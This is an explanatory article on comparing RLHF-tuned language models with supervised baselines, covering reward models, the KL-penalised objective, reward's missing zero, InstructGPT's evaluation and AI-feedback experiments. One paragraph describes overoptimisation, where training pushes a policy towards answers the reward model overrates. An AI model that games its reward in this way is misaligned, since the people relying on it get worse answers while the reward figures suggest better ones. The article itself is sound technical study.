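# Comparing RLHF-tuned language models with supervised baselines on reward

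## What is compared, and what is reward?

Papers on chat models often report that the RLHF model earns a higher average reward than the SFT model. The two are usually versions of one language model at different stages of training. Developers make the SFT model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to imitate example answers. The RLHF model typically starts as a copy of the SFT model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts it until its answers earn high rewards from a reward model. The reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers fit it to human judgments about which of two answers is better.

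The best-known early version of this recipe is OpenAI's InstructGPT, presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and leading developers now train in many rounds. The comparison is still easiest to state for the older recipe, because it has one SFT model and one RLHF model made from it.

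### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining sets the model's parameters $\theta$ by lowering a loss over a very large body of text. For one text $x_1,\dots,x_T$, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) write it out in *RLHF Deciphered*, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

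The loss is small when the model $\pi_\theta$ gives high probability to the token that actually came next. It doesn't measure whether a reply is useful. In Lambert's example, a freshly pretrained model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering.

SFT keeps this loss and changes the data. Developers collect prompts $x$ with good answers $y$, and minimise

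$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big].$$

Trainers mask the prompt so that the sum includes only the answer's tokens and the model learns to write replies rather than predict users' questions. The trained model is called a policy, which means a language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

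This loss has no term for whether one answer is better than another. It raises the probability of the example answer and gives no credit to a different answer that is equally good. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that good examples are expensive to write and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely determine a single correct reply. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and RLHF relies on this.

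### Preference pairs and the reward model

The raw data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that a labeller chose and the answer $y_l$ that the labeller rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs.

To get from pairs to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. If we write each strength as $p=e^{r}$, with $r$ the reward, this becomes

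$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Solving for the difference gives

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}.$$

A reward difference is therefore the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward answer has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. A single score, such as 4.2, can't be converted into a probability this way.

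The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new ending. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed the layer that produces token probabilities and trained the rest to output one number. The loss for a reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if they tie and 2.13 if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly when their current order is wrong. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

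The Bradley–Terry model is a convenient simplification that assumes one hidden score per answer explains every labeller's choices. When two labellers want different things from an answer, the fitted score can only be a compromise between their preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

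### The RLHF objective

With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}\big).$$

The expectation is the average reward for the policy's answers to sampled prompts. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the SFT model's. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Most work that follows InstructGPT's pattern optimises the objective with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much the policy can change in a single update.

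The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on a limited set of answers and can be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. Without the penalty, training may push the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, so the score rises while quality stalls or falls (overoptimisation). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty only keeps the policy close to its starting point and does not correct the reward model.

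The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

It is the SFT model with its probabilities reweighted, and $Z(x)$ makes them add up to one. With $\beta=0.5$, if one answer scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4.

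The SFT model is one of the candidate policies, and its penalty is zero. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the whole objective, and its own penalty cannot be negative, so its average reward cannot be lower than the SFT model's. A higher average reward on the training prompts, scored by the training reward model, is therefore the expected result of successful optimisation. The result is more informative when the prompts or the scorer differ from those used in training.

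Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It solves the equation above for the reward, substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels, and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Comparing a DPO model with an SFT baseline on reward requires an external scorer. The DPO model's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$, is unsuitable because its average is never negative over the DPO model's own answers and never positive over the SFT model's, regardless of the answers' quality.

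### Average reward as a formula

Call each kind of situation in which one tests the models a scenario, represented by a set of prompts. Suppose there are $S$ scenarios, and scenario $s$ has $n_s$ prompts. For each prompt $x_{si}$, sample $m$ answers $y_{sij}$ from the policy and score them. Average the scores within each scenario, then combine the scenario averages with weights $w_s$ that sum to one:

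$$\bar R(\pi)=\sum_{s=1}^{S} w_s\,\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x_{si},y_{sij}),\qquad y_{sij}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_{si}).$$

The claim is then that $\bar R(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})-\bar R(\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ is greater than zero. This is the same kind of average as in the RLHF objective, except that the tester's scenarios and weights have taken the place of the training prompts. Every symbol in the formula conceals a decision:

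- Which supervised model serves as the baseline $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and how much effort went into it?
- Who or what supplies $r$? It may be the reward model from training, a held-out one that nobody optimised against, or people. Chaudhari and colleagues note that even with people on both sides the evaluation reward can differ from the training reward, because the raters may be different people.
- How do the models produce their answers? Sampling temperature and length limits matter here, and so does best-of-n, which raises an SFT model's score with no further training by returning the highest-scoring of several draws.
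- Which scenarios are in the test, and do their prompts come from the same source as the training prompts?
- What are the weights? Equal weights per scenario, equal weights per prompt and weights by real-world usage are three different averages.

Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments show that even choosing a scorer is complicated. They trained policies against smaller reward models and scored the answers with a larger one. Because the larger model was trained on the same preference data and might share the smaller models' errors, they also had a language model not trained on those data pick the better of two answers. They reported average reward and, separately, win rate, the share of prompts on which the tuned model's answer beats the SFT model's.

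### The missing zero

Return to the reward-model loss. It contains the two scores for a prompt only through their difference. Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and define $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_w)-r'(x,y_l)=r(x,y_w)+c(x)-r(x,y_l)-c(x)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l),$$

and the loss is exactly the same. The constant can be 3 for one prompt and −50 for the next. Preference data cannot tell the two reward models apart, and Rafailov and colleagues show that reinforcement learning cannot either, since both lead to the same optimal policy. Reward has no natural zero, and the position of the zero may differ from prompt to prompt.

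The table shows how this affects a comparison. It gives the scores of one SFT model and one RLHF model on two prompts, before and after adding 3 to every score on prompt A.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| RLHF model | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.95 |
| SFT model, A shifted by 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 |
| RLHF model, A shifted by 3 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.45 |

Both averages rise, but the RLHF model's lead stays at 0.45 because the constant appears once in each average and cancels in the difference. Suppose instead that someone tested the RLHF model on prompt A and the SFT model on prompt B. The RLHF model would be behind on the original scores, 1.5 to 2.0, but ahead after the shift, 4.5 to 2.0. The two reward models fit the preference data equally well, so those data provide no basis for choosing between the two results.

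So the two models must answer the same prompts, with the same weights. That is easy to arrange and also easy to break by accident, for instance by dropping the prompts on which one of the models ran past a length limit. Quoting an average from somebody else's paper breaks it too, unless the prompts and the reward model are identical. And a score of 4 on coding prompts beside a score of 1 on requests for advice is no evidence that the model is better at coding. Win rate escapes the problem, as each of its comparisons stays within one prompt. (The zero is a separate issue from the unit: multiplying scores does change the predicted preferences, and rescaling some scenarios can change an average over all of them.)

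Developers often set a zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the labellers' own example answers scored 0 on average. This fixes one constant for the whole data set, but not the separate constants for individual prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median or minimum of several reward models' scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own constants. They therefore added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in every pair towards zero. Scores then sit around zero on each training prompt, which makes different reward models easier to combine but, by design, makes the scores of little use for judging whether one prompt received better answers than another.

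*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured these offsets for six open reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of prompts with human-rated answers. Between 34% and 64% of the variation in reward scores was between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. For human ratings of the same answers, the figure was about zero. A score threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, an older set, kept between 46% and 60% of those in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect real differences in quality, since the answers in the two sets also differ, but it suggests that raw scores don't carry over reliably from one prompt set to another.

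However, the offsets evidently carry some information about which prompts have good answers, even though the pairwise loss doesn't train reward models to learn this. On HelpSteer, where human ratings vary somewhat by prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each reward model to pick the top 30% of answers from the whole pool. When they first subtracted a typical score for each prompt, the answers they picked were worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4.

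Other kinds of training data would constrain the constants. A reward model trained to predict absolute ratings is penalized for any error in the offset. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would also constrain the constants, since $c(x)$ no longer cancels, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to confine comparisons to a single prompt. *WildReward* (2026) takes the first approach, placing signals of satisfaction from real user conversations on a common scale, and reports more consistent scores across prompts than conventional reward models give. The advantage is hard to see on HelpSteer, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the answers it selected had a mean helpfulness of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the other six. For comparing two policies, it is still cheaper and safer to run both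 on the same prompts.

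## How did InstructGPT make the comparison?

OpenAI had already made this kind of comparison on a single task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues used the same method to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large pretrained model, to handle whatever its customers asked.

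### Where the prompts came from

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try out its models. Customers wrote these prompts for early InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained by SFT alone. People rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labellers had to write the first batch of prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, kept at most 200 per user, and split the training, validation and test sets by user. One user's prompts often resemble each other, so a random split would have put prompts very similar to the training prompts into the test set.

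InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, while customers wrote 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of those for reinforcement learning. The test used 3,196 prompts, also written by customers. These averaged 115 tokens, compared with 166 for the reinforcement learning prompts and 408 for the SFT prompts. The test prompts were therefore closer in source and length to the RLHF model's training prompts than to the SFT model's, and some of the RLHF model's lead may come from training on similar prompts. The SFT data was also less varied than the figure of 13,000 suggests, because the team made several prompts from the same instruction by swapping the worked examples in it.

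Each scenario counted according to how often customers asked for it, as nobody set separate weights. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of the prompts were requests to generate text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were for brainstorming and 1.9% were for extracting information from a text. Over 96% of the data was in English.

### The baselines, and how the team strengthened them

The models came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. There were two RLHF versions. One, called PPO after the algorithm, follows the objective with a KL penalty. The other, PPO-ptx, also keeps training on ordinary pretraining text, and it is the version that the name InstructGPT usually refers to. Their opponents were:

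- GPT-3 as pretrained.
- GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, a fixed text placed before the user's instruction to get the model to follow it.
- The SFT models.
- Two 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models fine-tuned on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, public collections that rephrase standard language tasks as instructions.

Careless versions of these baselines would have been easy to beat, so the team selected them by reward. To find the prefix, two authors each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates, and the team kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on validation prompts. For the FLAN and T0 models, the team tried different learning rates and kept the checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) with the highest reward. On FLAN, the reward levelled off after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have helped.

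The SFT model shows most clearly why the selection rule matters. Its validation loss, measured on examples held out of training, began to worsen after one epoch (one pass through the data). Training would usually stop there, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs because both the reward score and people's ratings kept improving. This is plausibly because the loss doesn't count good answers that are worded differently from the examples. They also searched over five to seven learning rates and picked the final model by its reward on validation prompts.

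For each baseline, the InstructGPT team chose the version they had trained that scored highest on the reward that RLHF optimises, without using the test prompts. If they had instead stopped training after one epoch, part of the RLHF model's lead in average reward would have come from a badly chosen stopping point, which anyone could fix without reinforcement learning.

Picking the best of a few SFT checkpoints still doesn't make the comparison even, because it is weak optimisation compared with 256,000 rounds of answering a prompt and adjusting to the score. It also doesn't improve the example answers the SFT model learns from, so their quality remains a separate question.

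Selecting the supervised baselines by reward model score is fair for comparing human preference only to the extent that the score tracks human preference. For the PPO models, Ouyang and colleagues compared learning rates by human ratings and kept the checkpoints that people rated highest. This made the comparison slightly uneven, because they selected the RLHF models on something close to human preference, the main measure, and the baselines on a proxy for it. The proxy was sensible, since they found that reward predicted human preference better than validation loss did, and I expect the effect to be small compared with the gaps in the results.

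The main comparison is also not quite a before-and-after one, because reinforcement learning started from a separate supervised model rather than the 16-epoch SFT baseline. That model had trained for two epochs on the same example answers, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The choice of starting point seems to have mattered little, because human ratings of the PPO models changed only slightly across the variants the team tried.

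Despite the tuning, the SFT model may have been a weak baseline in some cases. The labellers' example answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on the prompts they had written themselves. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for a model to complete, the SFT model was the least toxic, but labellers found its continuations the least plausible and ranked it last. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was giving very short or degenerate answers.

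### Human preference as the headline measure

The InstructGPT team used average reward mainly for tuning and selecting models. Their main measure for comparing models was win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Labellers ranked several models' answers to the same prompt, and the team computed how often each model's answer ranked above the SFT model's. They chose that baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models compared.

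The labellers were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for the reward model, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A comparison of average rewards would not have reflected this change, because the reward model was trained on the earlier rankings.

These are the win rates that Ouyang and colleagues give as numbers, all for 175-billion-parameter models and with 95% confidence intervals:

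| Model | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) | SFT | 73.4 ± 2% |
| FLAN model | SFT | 29.8 ± 2% |
| T0 model | SFT | 26.8 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | FLAN model | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | T0 model | 79 ± 4% |

Plain PPO also beat the SFT model. The paper shows its win rate only in a plot, but reports no large difference in preference between PPO and PPO-ptx. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward lead of about one point on every prompt would produce a 73.4% win rate. But a 73.4% win rate doesn't imply a uniform one-point lead, since a mixture of large leads and small deficits could produce the same rate.

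The win rates don't quite match the team's overall ranking, which places the SFT model above GPT-3 with a prefix. InstructGPT beat the SFT model at least as often as it beat GPT-3 with a prefix. The two intervals overlap, so this may be noise, but it is still a reason not to infer a precise quality ranking from win rates against different opponents. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the three figures against the SFT model from the introduction to the conference version but kept the conclusion.

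In the best-known result, which OpenAI reported in its announcement, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That gap includes the effects of all training after pretraining, both SFT and RLHF. Only the comparison with the SFT model comes close to isolating what RLHF added.

A reward model trained on the preferences of about 40 contractors might have captured only those contractors' tastes. To check, the team hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. Their rankings were similar to those of the training labellers, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The team also divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and those of the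 group left out with 69.6 ± 0.9%. These results are good evidence against overfitting to individuals. They are weaker evidence about the public's preferences, because the second group came from the same vendors and neither group consisted of the customers who had written the prompts.

### A second test, on prompts written for GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues worried that their test was unfair to GPT-3. Customers had written the test prompts for models that follow instructions, whereas GPT-3 continues text. In the paper's illustrative examples, someone using InstructGPT asks for ten science fiction books to read next, while someone using GPT-3 types a heading about baby names and the first two entries of a numbered list for the model to continue. Testing GPT-3 on the first kind of prompt partly measures whether the user knew how to prompt it.

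The InstructGPT paper therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. It left out GPT-3 with a prefix because these prompts already suited GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than before.

That largely answers the objection about GPT-3. The phrasing was already less of a problem for the SFT baseline, because customers wrote the original prompts for early InstructGPT models that were themselves SFT models. Both tests still used prompts from OpenAI's own customers, many of whom came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Later studies used prompts that were much less similar to the training data.

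### Regressions on public benchmarks

The team also ran the models on public data sets with known answers, where the ranking looks different. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when given a few worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
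| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain PPO scored well below the SFT model on four of the five tasks, even though labellers preferred its answers to customers' prompts. The translation scores show that some of the loss relative to GPT-3 had already appeared with SFT. Ouyang and colleagues argue that such data sets are a poor guide to what customers want, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. This argument weights tasks by their share of overall use, and a customer who mainly needs translation would weight them differently.

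PPO scored higher than the SFT model on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. With a question-and-answer prompt, automatic scoring rated 27% of the SFT model's answers and 75% of PPO's as both truthful and informative. The team acknowledges that the automatic scores overstated PPO's gains, but human evaluation also found small but significant gains over GPT-3.

Mixing pretraining text into training reduced the regressions better than a stronger KL penalty did, which is why InstructGPT introduced PPO-ptx. In experiments with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply lowered the reward on validation prompts. Giving the pretraining text more weight also lowered the reward, but human ratings changed little with the exact weight, so average reward alone would have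 overstated the drawback.

### The missing comparisons

The RLHF model had advantages besides its training method. Labellers ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for its reward model, in addition to the example answers that both models used, and training the largest PPO-ptx model took about twelve times as much computation as training the largest SFT model. The comparison did not include a supervised model for which labellers had put the same extra effort into writing more or better example answers. Stiennon and colleagues had also lacked such a baseline, which they attributed to the cost of collecting the data.

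The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses the reward model or the rankings without reinforcement learning. One could apply best-of-n to the SFT model, or fine-tune it on the answers that labellers liked best. Ouyang and colleagues list imitating a subset of the comparison data among the methods still to try. OpenAI later released a model of roughly that type, davinci-002. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, it was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and highly scored model samples, while its successor, davinci-003, was trained with PPO against a reward model. Scale AI supplied labellers for this work and had an interest in the result, and the two models may differ in more than their training method. Without such a baseline in the original experiment, one cannot tell how much of the 73.4% came from the information in the rankings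 and how much from reinforcement learning.

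## Which supervised model is a fair baseline?

Whether a missing baseline matters depends on the claim. "RLHF beat SFT" can mean at least four different things, and comparing against a supervised model that settles one claim may be useless for another.

| Claim | Baseline it needs | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| This training stage helped | The exact SFT checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began | Whether the two models already differed before that stage |
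| Preferences beat demonstrations | SFT on the same prompts, with an equal labelling budget spent on written answers | Whether more labelling of any kind would have helped |
| Reinforcement learning beats imitation | SFT on the preferred answers, or on answers from the best available teacher | Whether SFT lost only because its examples were poor |
| Tuning was needed | The base model with a carefully chosen prompt | Whether the untuned model could already do the task |

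A developer can easily test whether a training stage helped, because it already has the checkpoint from before that stage. In 2023, Interconnects' *RLHF progress* reported such a test for Tülu 2 70B, an open chat model trained with DPO. The test used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 chooses between a model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model. After one pass through the preference data, the win rate was 5 points higher than the SFT model's, and a second pass added another 4 points. This links the gain, as judged by GPT-4, to preference training, but two more passes of SFT on good answers might have raised the win rate as much. The team had also completed only one run.

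The hard part of comparing training on preferences with training on demonstrations is matching the labeling effort. Suppose that ranking one prompt's answers takes half as long as writing one good answer. In the time spent on the 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model, labelers could then have written 16,500 more examples, so the fair baseline would be an SFT model trained on about 29,500 examples instead of 13,000. A real comparison would need to measure how long ranking takes relative to writing.

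SFT on the preferred answers, which uses the winning answer from each pair and ignores the losing one, is the natural control for the claim that reinforcement learning beats imitation. Rafailov and colleagues included this baseline in their summarisation tests as Preferred-FT. According to the text reproduced in *GPT-4 vs. Humans*, it started from the same SFT model as DPO and PPO. If either method outperforms Preferred-FT, the lead can't come from a better starting point or better winning answers.

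Whether tuning was needed at all depends on how good the base model's prompt is. Just adding a prefix to GPT-3's prompt noticeably narrowed InstructGPT's lead over it.

### What to hold equal

Both models should start from the same pretrained model and train on prompts from the same pool. At test time they should get the same system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's message) and the same limit on answer length. If the limit cuts off one model's answers more often than the other's, it will lower the first model's scores for reasons unrelated to training. Decoding settings, including any use of best-of-n, should match too.

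The resources used to train each model are harder to match. RLHF's data total should include the labels used to train the reward model, even if another team collected them. Its compute total should include generating the policy's answers during training, often several for each prompt. Tuning effort includes the number of learning rates and checkpoints the team tried and the measure it used to choose among them. Selecting SFT checkpoints by reward therefore made InstructGPT's comparison fairer.

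No experiment can equalise all of this at once. If both methods use the same 10,000 prompts, with one example per prompt for SFT and eight sampled answers per prompt for reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning trains on eight times as many answers. Giving SFT eight examples per prompt removes that difference but may multiply the labelling cost. It makes sense to match the quantity the claim is about and report the others.

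### When the critic is stronger than the teacher

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* how much the outcome can depend on the quality of the SFT examples. They studied AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers in place of people. Popular open SFT data sets contained answers by GPT-3.5, whereas the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback stage therefore had a better source of supervision than the SFT stage, so comparing the two stages couldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the source.

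Their prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, reduced to about 46,000 single-turn instructions. The base models were from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Stronger models served as teacher, critic and evaluator. The teacher (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude) wrote example answers, the critic (GPT-4 or Claude) picked the better of two answers for training, and the evaluator did the same in the final test.

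The feedback pipeline had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts.
2. For each of the other 90%, pair an answer from the teacher with one from the newly tuned model, and let the critic choose between them.
3. Train the model on these choices with DPO.

The competing SFT models used the teacher's answers to all of the prompts. The team chose the 10/90 split because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first SFT examples and very little after that, so the feedback pipeline lost little by using only a tenth of them. The team also found that the pipeline worked better when each pair included a teacher's answer than when both answers were sampled from the model being trained, which is the usual practice.

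The test used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, none of which appeared in the training prompts. The evaluator compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, the PPO-trained model that Scale AI had described.

With GPT-3.5 as teacher, AI feedback improved every base model over SFT, often by more than 10 percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. When the team had the critic write the SFT examples instead, SFT on GPT-4's or Claude's answers matched or beat the whole feedback pipeline for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback stage added little or nothing to SFT on GPT-4's answers. A smaller check with Claude on Llama 7B gave the same result.

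The paper plots most of its win rates by base model without printing the values. It does print them for an experiment in which Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, both first tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, swapped preference data:

| Model trained on GPT-4's feedback | Pairs containing Llama 7B's answers | Pairs containing Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

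The uncertainty on each figure is about 1.7 points. Swapping the data changed the win rate by less than 3 points, while switching the base model changed it by more than 20. If an RLHF model and its supervised baseline have different base models, the RLHF model's lead could therefore be due entirely to pretraining.

For Mistral, Sharma and colleagues report that DPO gained 14.4 points, which puts the SFT starting point at about 57%. When they repeated the test with PPO and a separate reward model, the best of five settings gained only 3.4 points. In another setting, the checkpoint with the highest validation reward had a slightly lower win rate than the SFT model. They suspect that a tight compute budget limited PPO. SFT on GPT-4's answers gained more than either method, roughly 20 to 23 points depending on how one reads their wording. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found PPO ahead of DPO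 by at most 1.2% in general domains, so a better PPO run would probably have narrowed the gap to SFT on GPT-4's answers without closing it.

The team tried three learning rates for SFT and only one for DPO, which favours SFT a little, although DPO started from the best SFT checkpoint and inherited some of the benefit. The same model was critic and evaluator, with the same instructions in both roles. Sharma and colleagues point out that this should favour AI feedback, since the pipeline trains a model on the preferences that the test measures, which makes SFT's strong results more surprising. But the overlap may also help SFT, because SFT trains a model to imitate GPT-4's answers and GPT-4 may rate its own style more highly. A judge that was neither teacher nor critic would have avoided both biases.

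### Why imitation can win

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy bandit problem in which a policy picks one of 100 actions and receives a reward. A strong teacher's choices cluster around the 80th percentile of the true reward and a weak student's around the 40th. The SFT policy imitates 500,000 actions drawn from the teacher. For the feedback policy, they drew 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labelled them using the true reward and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to the labels. They then solved the RLHF objective exactly for that reward, with the student as the starting policy and $\beta=0.1$.

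The SFT policy's choices were more spread out, but it earned higher expected reward. The feedback policy improved on the student but stayed well below the teacher.

The difficulty is that this solution only reweights the student's own probabilities. For a good action $a$ to become more probable than a mediocre action $b$, its learned reward must be higher by more than

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a)}.$$

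If the student picks $b$ a million times as often as $a$, the required lead is $0.1\times 13.8$, or about 1.4 points. The true reward might contain such a lead, but the learned reward probably won't, because 500,000 pairs contain only a million draws and $a$ is likely to appear once or not at all. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the required lead but makes the policy depend more on the learned reward where it has the least training data.

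Training on feedback can outperform imitating the teacher if the student already produces some answers better than the teacher's. A small $\beta$ then concentrates the policy on those answers, whereas imitation reproduces the teacher's whole range of quality.

The bandit problem only partly matches the experiments with language models. Both actions in a bandit pair come from the student, whereas one answer in every experimental pair came from the teacher. With GPT-4 as teacher, the data therefore did contain good answers, yet the feedback stage still added little. Sharma and colleagues offer a second hypothesis, that the base models limit how much feedback can achieve. The swapped preference data are consistent with this hypothesis, but they come from only two base models.

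### Human feedback and the objection about information

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback, where they regard the gains of RLHF over SFT as well documented. They attribute those gains to people often being better at judging answers than at writing good examples. A labeller paid to write thousands of answers may lack the time, incentive or knowledge to write a detailed one, but may still prefer the detailed answer when choosing between two. The short example answers from InstructGPT's labellers are consistent with this. With GPT-4 the gap is smaller or absent, since the model that judges an answer can also write a good one, and reading two long answers may take more computation than writing one.

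Feedback quality is a less likely explanation for the difference. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that training on AI preferences performed about as well as training on human preferences in summarisation and in helpful and harmless dialogue. The supply of good examples differs more clearly between the two settings.

Someone defending RLHF could object that a stronger teacher gives SFT information that was not available to RLHF. This is correct as a description, and the difference can be roughly estimated. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4 influenced the feedback pipeline only by choosing between two answers on 90% of the prompts, or about 41,400 of them. Each choice carries at most one bit, so the total is at most about 5 kilobytes. The 46,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote for SFT contain vastly more information.

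How far the objection succeeds depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that reinforcement learning makes better use of the same information, SFT on GPT-4's answers is an unfair baseline, and SFT on the preferred answers is the right one. But if a developer is deciding whether to ask GPT-4 for answers or feedback, the extra information in the answers is the reason to choose them, and leaving them out of the comparison would overstate the value of feedback. The experiment with GPT-4 as both teacher and critic also partly answers the objection, because both methods had GPT-4's answers and the feedback stage still contributed little.

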